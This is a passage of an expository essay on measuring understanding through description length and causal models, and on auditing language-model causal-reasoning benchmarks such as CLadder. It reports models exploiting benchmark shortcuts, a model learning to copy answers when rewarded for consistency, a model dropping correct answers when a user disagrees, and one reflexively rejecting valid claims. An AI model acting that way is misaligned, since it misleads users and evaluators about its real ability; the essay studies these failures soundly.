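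### Counting the bits

The minimum description length principle, which comes from statistics, turns these ideas into a measurement. The description length of data D under a hypothesis H is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that state the data to someone who already has the hypothesis.

Suppose the receiver already knows the times for the same 1,000 fall distances. A table uses 16 bits per distance. Suppose also that a formula, including its value of g, takes 300 bits, and that its errors are small enough for 3 bits to specify which of eight possible corrections each distance needs.

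| Number of falls | Table | Formula and corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 bits | 330 bits |
| 1,000 | 16,000 bits | 3,300 bits |
| 2,000 | 32,000 bits | 6,300 bits |

Doubling the data from 1,000 falls to 2,000 adds 16,000 bits to the table but only 3,000 bits to the formula's total. Those 3,000 bits are all corrections, and the formula itself stays at 300 bits. The formula becomes the shorter description at 24 falls. With fewer falls, length alone is no reason to prefer it.

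The sum also determines how much extra length a gain in accuracy justifies. A formula with a term for air resistance might take 400 bits to state and leave 1 bit of error per fall. That is 100 bits more than the formula without the term, but it saves 2 bits on every fall, so the total description is shorter once there are more than 50 falls. More data can therefore justify a more complicated model.

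*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) uses the same sum to define memorisation. A hypothesis achieves genuine compression only if L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D), where L(D) is the length of the data listed outright. Memorisation is the limiting case of zero genuine compression. The length of the system's model then grows with the number of examples instead of with the complexity of the regularities behind them. Growth in L(H) is the relevant sign of memorisation, since the corrections, L(D | H), grow with the data under any imperfect formula. Freeborn expects most real systems to fall between the extremes, storing some examples outright and using rules for the rest.

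### A kernel and what it generates

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld applies description length to human understanding. On his account, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, more compact representation. She must also have some idea of which information is relevant. She holds a small kernel in her head and a process for unpacking it.

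Wilkenfeld's first example is a logic class. Students who have just crammed for an exam may be able to recite more facts than their teacher, including a 20- or 30-step derivation of De Morgan's laws. Wilkenfeld has not memorised the derivation, but he can rebuild it from a few basic facts and rules. A fellow graduate student once memorised an entire proof that a logical system was sound, so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten a step, he would have been stuck, whereas a logician could have worked it out.

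The other main example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*. A high-school textbook can state its most important results in a few principles about supply and demand. Someone who remembers these principles can say what will probably happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast, without memorizing much about the oil industry.

Wilkenfeld considers the objection that some compression has nothing to do with understanding. If a proof contains a run of similar symbols, a shorthand for the run makes the proof shorter to store but no clearer. He replies that his account concerns compression that people can use to reconstruct what they need, and that hardly anyone could remember a proof by its strings of symbols. This reply doesn't help someone assessing a machine, because Wilkenfeld says that such an encoding would suit a computer perfectly well. A compact file is therefore weaker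 evidence of understanding than a compact human memory.

Another objection is that a person can understand an event without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld's six-year-old daughter knows that he came home late because a meeting ran long, but she has no wider theory of meetings. He grants her some understanding, since his account only ranks how well people understand. He ranks his spouse higher because she knows what makes meetings run long and can infer more from the same remark.

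His account also need not be unfair to people with excellent memories, who have no need to compress, because he points out that they can store both the answers and a rule for deriving them. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart and can also derive it by repeated addition. A tester who finds stored answers in a system therefore cannot conclude that it lacks a rule.

Wilkenfeld says that scientists who rely on a computer for calculations still understand a theory when the computer freezes, because they know what kind of result to expect and how to set up the calculation, and they remember earlier results. Someone who only knows which button to press understands very little.

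A tenth-degree curve fits 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve more closely than the quadratic does. He concedes that the tenth-degree curve gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points, though the quadratic is better for predicting new ones. He may be conceding too much. The tenth-degree curve has eight more coefficients, which take 128 bits at 16 bits each, so it is the shorter description only if it saves an average of nearly 6 bits per point.

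The disagreement that matters most for the causal-model criterion is over whether understanding requires knowledge of causes. Wilkenfeld sees causal knowledge as one of several good ways to compress information. People understand mathematics, which has no causes. He argues that even an event like the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand can be understood largely through its effect, the First World War. From the war, one can infer that the victim was important and that foreigners probably killed him. These inferences from effect to cause are legitimate, but a person who can make only these may not know what would happen if someone intervened.

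### Compression without causation

The barometer shows how far a rule can compress data without being causal. An efficient code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event of probability p. Storms come on 31% of days, so a forecaster who ignores the barometer needs on average

0.31 × log₂(1/0.31) + 0.69 × log₂(1/0.69) = 0.893 bits a day

to record whether a storm came. If she uses the barometer, the probability of a storm is 0.656 after a fall and 0.132 otherwise, and the average drops to 0.687 bits. The saving is about 0.21 bits a day, or 206 bits over 1,000 days. She pays for it by stating two probabilities instead of one, which costs roughly 5 bits more at a sensible precision. The rule passes Freeborn's inequality easily, and by Dennett's definition the pattern is real.

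Now someone holds the needle down every day. The rule still gives a storm probability of 0.656, but storms come on 31% of days, and the cost becomes

0.31 × log₂(1/0.656) + 0.69 × log₂(1/0.344) = 1.25 bits a day.

That is 0.36 bits worse than ignoring the barometer altogether.

Freeborn argues that compression is necessary for understanding but not sufficient. His example is an image classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as the texture or the background of a picture. The classifier compresses its training data, but he writes that "it compresses noise rather than signal". The barometer is a harder case than the word "noise" suggests, because its correlation with storms will appear in every new set of records as long as nobody moves the needle.

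Freeborn adds a robustness test to exclude bad compression. The tester chooses a family of changes that vary irrelevant features without altering whatever determines the right answer, and the system's predictions should stay roughly the same under all of them. Hanging the barometer on another wall and pushing its needle are both such changes, because neither affects the weather. The rule passes when someone moves the barometer but fails when someone pushes the needle.

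The difficulty is choosing the changes. A tester who believes that falling barometer needles bring storms would class pushing the needle as a relevant change, and would see nothing wrong with a forecast that changed in response. Freeborn accepts that the choice depends on the tester's interests and says the tester must specify it. In the barometer's case, the tester also needs the right causal model to make that choice. Freeborn leaves causal understanding as an extension of his framework. It would require a model to represent P(p | do(X = x)) for the property p of interest.

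He also suggests that a robust system has probably achieved some compression, since a system that kept every detail of its training data would be fragile. But a lookup table large enough to include the changed cases would be robust without compression, so it is safer to test size and robustness separately.

### Why causal models stay compact

Some of a causal model's compactness comes from its graph. In *Compressing Graphs*, Morales Carbonell (2023) develops Wilkenfeld's account by modelling what a person understands as a compressible graph of connected items. He discusses Gardiner's example of two robots that hold the same facts about a topic, one as a list and the other with links between them. In a causal model, missing links save bits. Pressure, barometer and storm have eight possible combinations, so an unrestricted table of their probabilities needs seven numbers. The graph barometer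 ← pressure → storm needs five: one for pressure, two for the barometer and two for storms.

However, barometer → pressure → storm also needs five parameters, and so does storm → pressure → barometer. All three models fit the records equally well, so counting parameters cannot distinguish the causal one. An argument for it has to be based on the parameters' values.

That argument rests on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Under this principle, as stated in *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022), the distribution of each variable given its causes carries no information about the other mechanisms and does not influence them. For example, an engineer cannot learn how well a barometer works from how often pressure is low.

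In *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) express causal independence in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) accordingly defines two mechanisms as independent if their shortest joint description is no shorter than the sum of their separate shortest descriptions.

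In the barometer example, the causal model describes pressure and barometer with the probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The reversed model, which starts from the barometer, needs 0.34, 27/34 and 1/22. The easiest way to specify these three exactly is to give the causal probabilities and apply Bayes's rule. The reversed probabilities share information, so describing them separately repeats it. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) turns this into a method for two variables that chooses the direction with the shorter total description.

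The method gets a causal direction from observational data only by adding the assumption that nature's mechanisms are independent of one another, so it does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. The example is unusually favorable to the method because its causal probabilities are round numbers. Measured frequencies such as 0.2987 and 0.9031 would look no simpler than the probabilities for the reversed direction.

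*Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) derives a further consequence of independence from Janzing and Schölkopf's condition. Once one knows a variable's direct causes and its own mechanism, knowing the other mechanisms or earlier variables does not help compress it further. For example, knowing the pressure shortens the description of storms from 0.893 to 0.545 bits a day, and also knowing the barometer reading does not shorten it any more.

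The larger benefit appears when something in the domain changes. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* describes the sparse mechanism shift principle, which says that small changes tend to affect only a few factors of the causal factorisation. Suppose the weather station buys a cheaper barometer, which falls with probability 0.7 under low pressure and 0.2 under high pressure.

| Model | Probability | Old barometer | New barometer |
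|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | pressure is low | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Causal | barometer falls, given low pressure | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Causal | barometer falls, given high pressure | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Reversed | barometer falls | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Reversed | pressure is low, given a fall | 0.794 | 0.6 |
| Reversed | pressure is low, given no fall | 0.045 | 0.138 |

Both models keep their two probabilities for storms given pressure. The causal model therefore needs two of its five numbers re-estimated, and the barometer → pressure → storm model needs three. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) claims that a non-causal factorisation needs refitting as a whole, which is a stronger claim than this small example supports.

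With a new barometer, storm → pressure → barometer has just two numbers to re-estimate, the same as the causal model, so this change does not count against it. If the climate changes so that low pressure becomes more common, but the mechanisms stay the same, one number changes in the causal model and three change in each of the other two models.

The gap becomes large with more instruments. Suppose ten barometers respond to the pressure, each with independent errors. The causal model describes the pressure and barometers with 21 numbers, and replacing one barometer changes two of them. A model that goes from readings to pressure needs a probability of low pressure for each of the 1,024 combinations of readings, and replacing one barometer changes them all. The modeller could calculate the new probabilities from the 21 causal numbers instead of re-estimating them, but that would mean using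 the causal model.

The sparse mechanism shift principle describes a tendency with exceptions. Moving the station to another continent, for example, might change the pressure, the instruments and the way storms form all at once, and the causal model would then have to relearn as much as the other models.

### What the measurement cannot settle

No general method can compute the shortest description. Finding it would mean running every shorter program to see what it outputs, but some programs never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. Chaitin calls a program elegant if no smaller program in the same language gives the same output. He proves a related limit, that a mathematical theory cannot prove a program elegant if the program is much larger than the theory. If it could, a small routine could search the theory's proofs until it found such a program, then run it. The theory and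 the routine together would produce the same output from less code, so the program would not be elegant.

*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* notes that lossless compression approximates Kolmogorov complexity from above, which makes the test one-sided in practice. A compressed file shows that a description of that length exists, but a shorter one may exist even if the compressor fails to find it.

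Lengths also depend on the coding language. A language with a one-symbol command for "distance fallen" would reduce the 300-bit formula to almost nothing. Dennett addresses an extreme version of this, in which someone transmits a frame by sending its name, "F". Names for six frames can be short, but a general system would have to name every possible frame of 900 dots, and a name would take up to 900 bits. Translating between two general programming languages takes a program of fixed length, so their measurements can differ only by a constant. The constant is negligible beside a million observations, but it may run to thousands of bits, which would outweigh the difference between formulas of 300 and 400 bits. A tester should fix the language before seeing the rival models and disregard small differences.

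A neural network's parameter count is easy to get but is an unreliable measure of compactness. Freeborn explains why it misled earlier theorists, who expected a network with more parameters than training examples to memorise the examples and do badly on new ones. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, yet the same architectures generalised well when trained on real labels. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether a network has memorised its examples or learned to generalise. Very different weights can also compute the same function, and a small circuit inside a large network may perform most of the computation.

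Whether a network counts as compact also depends on what it is compared with. Freeborn trained a network with 697 parameters on 262,144 points of a landscape with a peak and a crater. At 32 bits per parameter, the network takes 22,304 bits, far less than a list of the points. But the formula that generated the landscape is shorter still, with three terms and a handful of constants. The network approximates the landscape with many flat pieces.

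A shorter model may also be less accurate, as EQUATION was. Description length fixes how much added size a given reduction in error justifies, but that trade-off may not suit the person who uses the model. Dennett imagines two gamblers who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and tolerates a lot of noise. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones calls noise and makes fewer errors, but each prediction takes him much more work. Both get rich, and Jones may do better because he can place more bets. Dennett says the choice may depend on how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can spare, neither of which appears in L(H) + L(D | H).

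### Usable proxies

A sequential prediction code measures compression without counting parameters. The system gives a probability for each item before seeing it. The tester then adds log₂(1/p) bits to a running total, where p is the probability the system gave to the item that occurred, and the system learns from that item. The total is a description length because a receiver with the same learning program could reconstruct the data from that many bits. With fall distances, a system that builds a table adds 16 bits for every new fall time, however many it has seen, while one that finds the formula needs many bits for the first few falls and then about 3 for each.

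The total leaves out any information the system started with. A language model trained on the test items may give each one a high probability and so appear to compress them, when its weights already contain the answers. This is contamination again, and including the weights in the total would bring back the problem of parameter counts. The tester can use newly generated items or train a system from scratch. The barometer rule also shortens the code when all the data are observational, so the tester should include some days on which someone moved the needle.

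A tester can also search for a formula that reproduces the system's answers and count the bits in it. This works well for small numerical domains, and people can read the result. But a table filled in by calculating ½gt² yields the same formula as EQUATION does, so finding a formula shows that the answers are compressible but not whether the system compresses them. Asking about times far outside the tested range helps, because a table has no entries there. If the search finds no formula, it may have been too narrow.

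The crudest proxy is a count of exceptions. The tester writes down a simple rule and counts the cases in which the system departs from it. Among 1,000 cases, recording each exception takes about 10 bits for its position and, if the answers are distances, up to 16 for the answer, so 20 exceptions take at most 520 bits. The tester can then double the number of cases, following Freeborn's definition of memorisation. If the list of exceptions hardly grows, the rule covers nearly everything the system does.

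If the list doubles, the system may be storing cases one by one. But the exceptions may instead share one cause, such as air resistance, and a single extra term would then remove them, much as Brown found a pattern in Jones's noise. The count also ignores the length of the rule, so anyone can reduce it to zero by writing the exceptions into the rule as extra clauses.

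## Testing language models with written what-if questions

A language model takes in text and returns text, so the simplest way to test it for causal understanding is to describe a domain and a change to it in writing, then ask what follows. The tester computes the right answer from a causal model, and a program can mark thousands of responses. On the best-known test of this kind, scores have risen since 2023 from little better than guessing to over 90%. This rise is good evidence that language models have causal models only if a system without one would struggle to score as well.

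### From a graph to a question

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released that test, CLadder, in 2023. It is a program that writes questions, and they published several sets of its questions along with it. To write one, the program

1. chooses a causal graph and a type of question;
2. chooses the probabilities that go with the graph;
3. chooses a story, which gives the variables everyday names;
4. fills in templates to put the graph, some of the probabilities and the question into words;
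5. computes the answer, which is always yes or no.

An item about the barometer might read: "Air pressure affects the barometer, and air pressure affects storms. When the barometer does not fall, the probability of a storm is 13%. When it falls, the probability is 66%. Will pushing the needle down increase the chance of a storm?" The answer is no, because the graph has no arrow from the barometer to storms.

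The program has ten types of question across Pearl's three levels. They include questions about the effect of an intervention, the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, and whether an event would still have happened in a particular case.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models were relying on facts about the story learned in training. In one variant, the causal relations defy common sense. In another, nonsense words replace the names of the variables, so a learned association between low pressure and storms doesn't help if the variables are called "plin" and "dorv". The nonsense words made essentially no difference to the scores.

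Jin and colleagues wrote that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality", but many later researchers treated a high score on their test as proof of formal causal reasoning. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, audited the test to see whether its scores could support that conclusion. They generated 9,866 new questions with Jin's program and gave them to older and newer models. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and GPT-4 got 71.0%; guessing would give about 50%. The best scores came from models with a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5.2 got 91.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5% and GPT-5.5 94.7% in that mode, and between 76.3% and 84.4% without it.

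### Comparing the first two probabilities

Many of CLadder's questions about the average effect of an intervention have the same form as the barometer item. They give the probability of the outcome without the treatment, then with it, and ask whether setting the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease" almost always gives the right answer, without using the graph or the names of the variables. The first two probabilities are enough even in questions that give as many as seven. The same method also works for questions about the effect on those who actually received a treatment.

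A system that relies on these percentages will get the barometer item wrong. Because 66% is more than 13%, it will answer that pushing the needle causes storms. A test with many such items would expose the system, but CLadder evidently has few.

The difference between the two probabilities is still the correct answer when nothing influences both the treatment and the outcome. In that case, by the second rule of do-calculus, setting the treatment changes the probability of the outcome just as much as seeing it does. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, used that rule to check the output of their question generator, UniCo. In their randomly drawn graphs, 73.5% of the questions about average effects could be answered correctly this way. So a designer who draws graphs at random and does not check them will probably produce a test on which confusing seeing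 with doing lowers a model's score very little.

Dai and colleagues cut the share of easy questions to 39.2% by rejecting many of them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 48.6% of the remaining easy questions correctly but only 17.8% of the others, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

CLadder has other regularities that are hard to notice from a few items. In its easy set, the causal mechanisms in the 37 realistic stories have consistent directions, so knowing the story is often enough to predict the answer. The hard set reverses the directions, which makes them just as predictable. For questions about collider bias (the false association that appears between two independent causes when someone selects cases by their common effect), the program's answer doesn't depend on the story. It is always no if the question is whether one variable affects the other, and always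 yes if the question is whether it does not.

### High scores without causal reasoning

To test how well these regularities predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were features such as the length of the question, the first, second and last probabilities, which of them was larger, and whether words such as "increase", "overall" or "through" appeared. It had no representation of the graph. It answered 86.8% of held-out questions correctly, more than GPT-5.6 Sol did without its reasoning mode.

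They also fine-tuned four open language models, which means training them further on a particular task. These models had probably not seen CLadder before, and they initially scored between 52.1% and 63.9% on the new questions. After training on 2,000 published CLadder questions with answers, all four scored over 80%, and after 16,000 they all scored over 94%. The models range from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, yet they improved at about the same rate. Clarke and colleagues would expect models of such different sizes to learn causal reasoning at different rates, so they take this as a sign that the models were picking up surface features.

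Commercial models could easily have learned the same features. CLadder's questions are in a large and growing number of public repositories, and researchers have used its data in more than twenty other evaluations. Maasch and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style output unprompted. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether it includes CLadder's questions.

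Clarke and colleagues then removed the background conditions, the causal graph or both from the questions. The scores of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Strictly, these questions no longer have a determinate answer, but a reader can often work out a missing graph from the story or the list of probabilities. For example, if a question gives the chance of a storm at each pressure, pressure presumably affects storms.

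Clarke and colleagues removed the first probability, the second, or all of them, and argued that accuracy should fall to chance (50%) in each case. But the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance, so the researchers concluded that the models were using other cues in the text.

Expecting 50% accuracy is too strict when one number is left. Suppose the two probabilities are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only the second can reasonably guess that it is the larger if it exceeds one half and the smaller otherwise, and will be right three times in four. This strategy can't explain the results when all the numbers are deleted, but everyday knowledge might, since the new questions used ordinary stories and a reader can guess which way many familiar causes work. The collider-bias questions never needed their numbers, but they make up only 4% of the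 set, so they can add about 2 points at most. Deleting the numbers from nonsense stories as well would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from everyday knowledge.

In another experiment, they deleted one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ran each version 100 times. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was wrong nearly every time when they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered an almost identical question correctly only 8% of the time, and removing any of several unimportant tokens raised that to nearly 100%. A person would find the two questions equally hard. GPT-5.2 appears to have run without its reasoning mode here. With that mode on, it answered 99.1% of questions of this type correctly, compared with 74.9% without it, so it may also be less sensitive to single words.

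Their last experiment used CounterBench, a separate set of 1,200 counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model they tried, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their reasoning modes, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, which is about chance.

### Do the models use the shortcuts?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the high scorers most likely learned the program's patterns from its published questions. They have shown that a system could score well that way. If a random forest can get 87%, a similar score is about as probable without a causal model as with one, so it is almost no evidence for either. It is harder to establish that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol work this way, and some of the audit's own figures suggest that they don't.

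| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who were treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactual without chance | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

A typical deterministic counterfactual question is "Would the alarm have rung if one of two people had not pressed the button?" The random forest does no better than chance on these questions, so its features cannot explain how the two language models get over 93% of them right, though a subtler surface pattern might. The wording of the collider bias questions reveals the answer, so a system that had absorbed the program's patterns should find these questions very easy. The random forest answers all of them correctly, but GPT-5.6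 Sol gets three in ten wrong.

Reasoning mode adds between 9 and 15 points to each model's total. This is another reason to doubt that the models only compare two numbers, since a model doing that would gain little from reasoning at length.

The CounterBench result is the hardest to interpret. The random forest was trained only on CLadder, yet it scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so the two tests must share surface patterns. Consistent with this, when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on data that another team had built from CLadder, its CounterBench score rose from 58.2% to 77.1%. Commercial models that relied on the same patterns should therefore have beaten chance on CounterBench. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that the commercial models do not seem to use the same features as the forest.

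The models may not be at chance. Clarke and colleagues report 50.4% on CounterBench for both OLMo-3-7B and the larger OLMo-3.1-32B, while Dai and colleagues report 58.2% and 68.3%, respectively. Neither paper explains the difference. The prompts may have differed, and Clarke and colleagues say they gave the commercial models a "one-word prompt", presumably one asking for a one-word answer. When every model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol scores about 50%, the reason could be unrelated to causal reasoning, such as a tendency to give the same answer to every question.

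But the best scores may be higher than good reasoning alone would produce. Dai and colleagues examined 50 CLadder questions and found problems in 8, such as missing conditions or ambiguous wording. If 16% of all the questions were faulty and a competent reasoner could only guess at those, it would get about 92% overall, less than GPT-5.5's 94.7%. With a sample of only 50, though, the true share of faulty questions could be anywhere from about 8% to 29%, and at 8% the same reasoner would get about 96%. A good reasoner can also often tell what a faulty question was meant to ask.

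Scores for each question type are therefore better evidence of understanding than the total score. A score of 94% on counterfactual questions that the random forest answers no better than chance is stronger evidence than 99% on questions about average effects, where the forest scores 97%.

### Fresh questions and leaked ones

The usual defence against contamination is to generate new questions. GPT-5.5 got 94.7% on the new CLadder questions and between 94.1% and 95.2% on the four published sets, so it had not simply memorised the published answers. But the fine-tuned models learned from published questions and did just as well on new ones. The same program writes both, so a model can do well on new questions by learning the program's patterns, without remembering any of the published ones.

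Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping a question generator and all its output private. If that isn't practical, they say, testers should always compare language models with a simpler model trained on the public questions. Testers can also screen out the questions on which a known shortcut works, as Dai and colleagues did.

Yes/no answers make matters worse, because a bad method is right half the time. In *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, a survey of tests and methods, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) give a similar warning about multiple-choice questions and add that marking only the final answer hides why a model fails. Asking for a number helps with both problems. If the question is how likely a storm is after someone pushes the needle down, 0.31 is right, and 0.656 shows that the model has confused pushing the needle down with seeing that it is low. Most of UniCo's questions require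 a number. In samples of 100 questions of each type, GPT-5.4-mini got 58% of the average effects right and 31% of the probabilities that a cause was necessary for its effect. It is a small model, so stronger ones may do much better.

Contamination is a matter of degree, and *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured experimentally how much it adds to a score. The test has 2,048 small programming tasks, each with four values to choose from. Only one value makes the program behave correctly, and it depends on an arbitrary private fact that nobody can work out from the task. Singh trained two versions of each model, each on the private facts for a different half of the tasks, with every fact shown 32 times in each of two formats. For each task, one version had seen the fact and the other had not, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancelled out.

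Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give with four choices. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. When Singh rebuilt the tasks with different names and structures but the same underlying choice, exposure still added 2.8 to 5.6 points. Rewriting a leaked test reduced the advantage in some cases but did not remove it.

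Subtracting these figures from a CLadder score would be a mistake, because Singh tested two open models on SQL and Python tasks that included no causal questions. The private facts were also arbitrary, so learning one didn't help with any other. But CLadder's patterns recur in thousands of questions, and exposure to them raised the scores of all four fine-tuned models by more than 30 points.

### Missing information and invalid claims

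Deleting needed information would be a fairer test if the model could decline to answer. A tester could allow "there is not enough information" as a reply and ask each question with and without a necessary number. A system that computes its answers from a causal model should detect that the number is missing, while one that relies on other cues will often answer anyway. However, a model that declines every question would also look careful.

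Testing models on matched valid and invalid claims deals with that weakness. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases from ten domains, including medicine and sport. In one case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball score better, but they also have more experience and train harder, so the claim that the ball improves their scores is invalid. If someone had handed out the balls at random, a similar claim could be valid. Geng and colleagues count valid and invalid claims separately.

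On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 96% of the invalid claims but accepted only 40% of the valid ones. It had apparently learned that "correlation is not causation" is usually a safe reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every invalid claim and accepted 60% of the valid ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 90% and GPT-4 Turbo made no mistakes. With only 50 valid cases, a single answer changes a model's acceptance rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

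The separate count also matters for interpreting another result from Geng and colleagues. In 1,360 cases where an association made a causal claim tempting but the right answer was no, GPT-5.2 wrongly accepted the claim 3.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.5%. A program that always answered no would have made no errors on these cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also helped to screen the initial cases, so the screening may have favoured cases it judged correctly.

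They also tested whether a model would keep a correct answer when a user disagreed. On 304 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2%, because it changed all its wrong answers and only a fifth of its right ones. A model whose accuracy falls sharply may still have a causal model and give way to the user, just as someone can know Newton's law and misapply it. But a score from a neutral test is a poor guide to how the model will answer a user who argues.

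### Changing a question and changing it back

Most of these tests need an answer key. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes double counterfactual consistency, a check that works without one. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again. It then reverses the change and answers a third time. The first and third answers should match.

For example, a shop has 12 apples and sells 5, so 7 are left. If it had sold 8 instead, 4 would be left. A third question then changes the number sold back to 5. A model that answers 7, 4 and 7 is consistent, and so is one that answers 6, 3 and 6, because the check does not depend on whether the answers are correct. Lin and colleagues see this as an advantage because it separates how a model handles changes from whether it knows the answers.

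Lin and colleagues tried this check on six small open models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, most of the models were more often accurate than consistent, which they attribute to memorised solutions. On CruxEval, a set of short Python programs, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. In the failures they examined, the fault was usually in the last change. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, repeated its first change instead of reversing it.

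A model can pass this check without working through either change. It can ignore both and answer 7, 7 and 7, or it can copy its first answer into the third. In the main version, all three answers are part of one continuous response, so the model can see the first when it writes the third. Lin and colleagues observed this kind of copying when they rewarded a model for consistency and trained it for too long. They suggest running the three steps separately if shortcuts are a concern. A tester should also grade the middle answer, at least for a sample, because it is the only one of the three that depends on the change.

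Testers who change one detail in a prompt need a baseline for how often the model changes its answer when the prompt is only reworded. They often omit it and treat any change in the answer as the effect of that detail. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) switched the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence in each question, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference is about seven questions and is not statistically significant, so these results don't show that the model is sensitive to gender.

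Yang and colleagues compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar number of words. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported effects of patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The method can still detect real effects, such as the clear gender bias it found when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

None of these experiments involved causal questions, but the same precaution applies to them. Suppose that a model lowers its storm forecast when "the barometer has fallen" becomes "someone has pushed the barometer down". The tester should also try "the barometer's reading has dropped", which should not change the forecast. With a causal question, the tester also knows how the answer should change. A forecast that moves from 0.656 to 0.31 when someone pushes the barometer down, but does not change under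 the paraphrase, is far better evidence than a count of changed answers. The result still depends on which paraphrases the tester chooses, because a model's answer can stay the same under one wording and change under another.

### Recalled facts and altered rules

A model can answer some causal questions correctly, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer, because its training text contains the answer. This is central to the "causal parrots" argument that language models merely repeat causal statements made by people. CLadder's variants help to separate memory from reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 94.1% with nonsense words and 95.2% when the causal relations defied common sense, against 94.2% on the easy set. Memory of how the world works can't explain the scores on those variants. But the scores don't rule out the shortcut of comparing the first two probabilities in a question, which works equally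 well with nonsense words.

Another way to separate reasoning from recall is to alter a familiar rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues gave models ordinary tasks and versions of them with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81. The altered task resembles an intervention, since it changes one mechanism and leaves everything else as it was. The models of the time often managed the altered versions to some extent, but they did consistently worse than on the familiar ones.

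A drop of this kind could mean either that a model has stored answers instead of a rule, or that it has the rule but little practice in using it with other settings. People who understand addition well are also slower and less accurate in base 9.

A more recent framework, RE-IMAGINE (2025), automatically produces altered versions of problems. One kind of alteration adds irrelevant information to an arithmetic problem, which should leave the answer unchanged. Another adds a condition that changes the answer. For example, if a baker has 24 rolls and sells 18, he has 6 left. If the problem adds that he gives one away when more than 5 remain, the answer becomes 5, but a model that has memorised the original problem will still output 6.

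Lin and colleagues used these altered problems to test whether requiring consistent answers could improve accuracy. They had each model answer repeatedly until its first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This substantially improved most models' accuracy on the altered arithmetic problems but helped little or not at all on the originals. Lin and colleagues suggest that the models had memorised the originals, so prompting them to reason could not help much. Accuracy on the originals may also have had less room to improve.

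The form of a question also affects how well a model answers it. Dai and colleagues wrote the same kinds of causal problem in symbols, as Python code and as stories. Qwen3-8B got 35.4% of the symbolic questions right, 16.1% of the code questions and 19.8% of the stories. If the model has a rule for these problems, the rule works best when they are written in symbols, like textbook exercises. But a wrong answer does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge, since a network can encode causal information that it does not use in its replies.

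### Exams made for people

A teacher can judge whether a student understands a concept from a handful of questions, even though the concept has countless applications. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may fail for a language model. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question will reveal the mistake.

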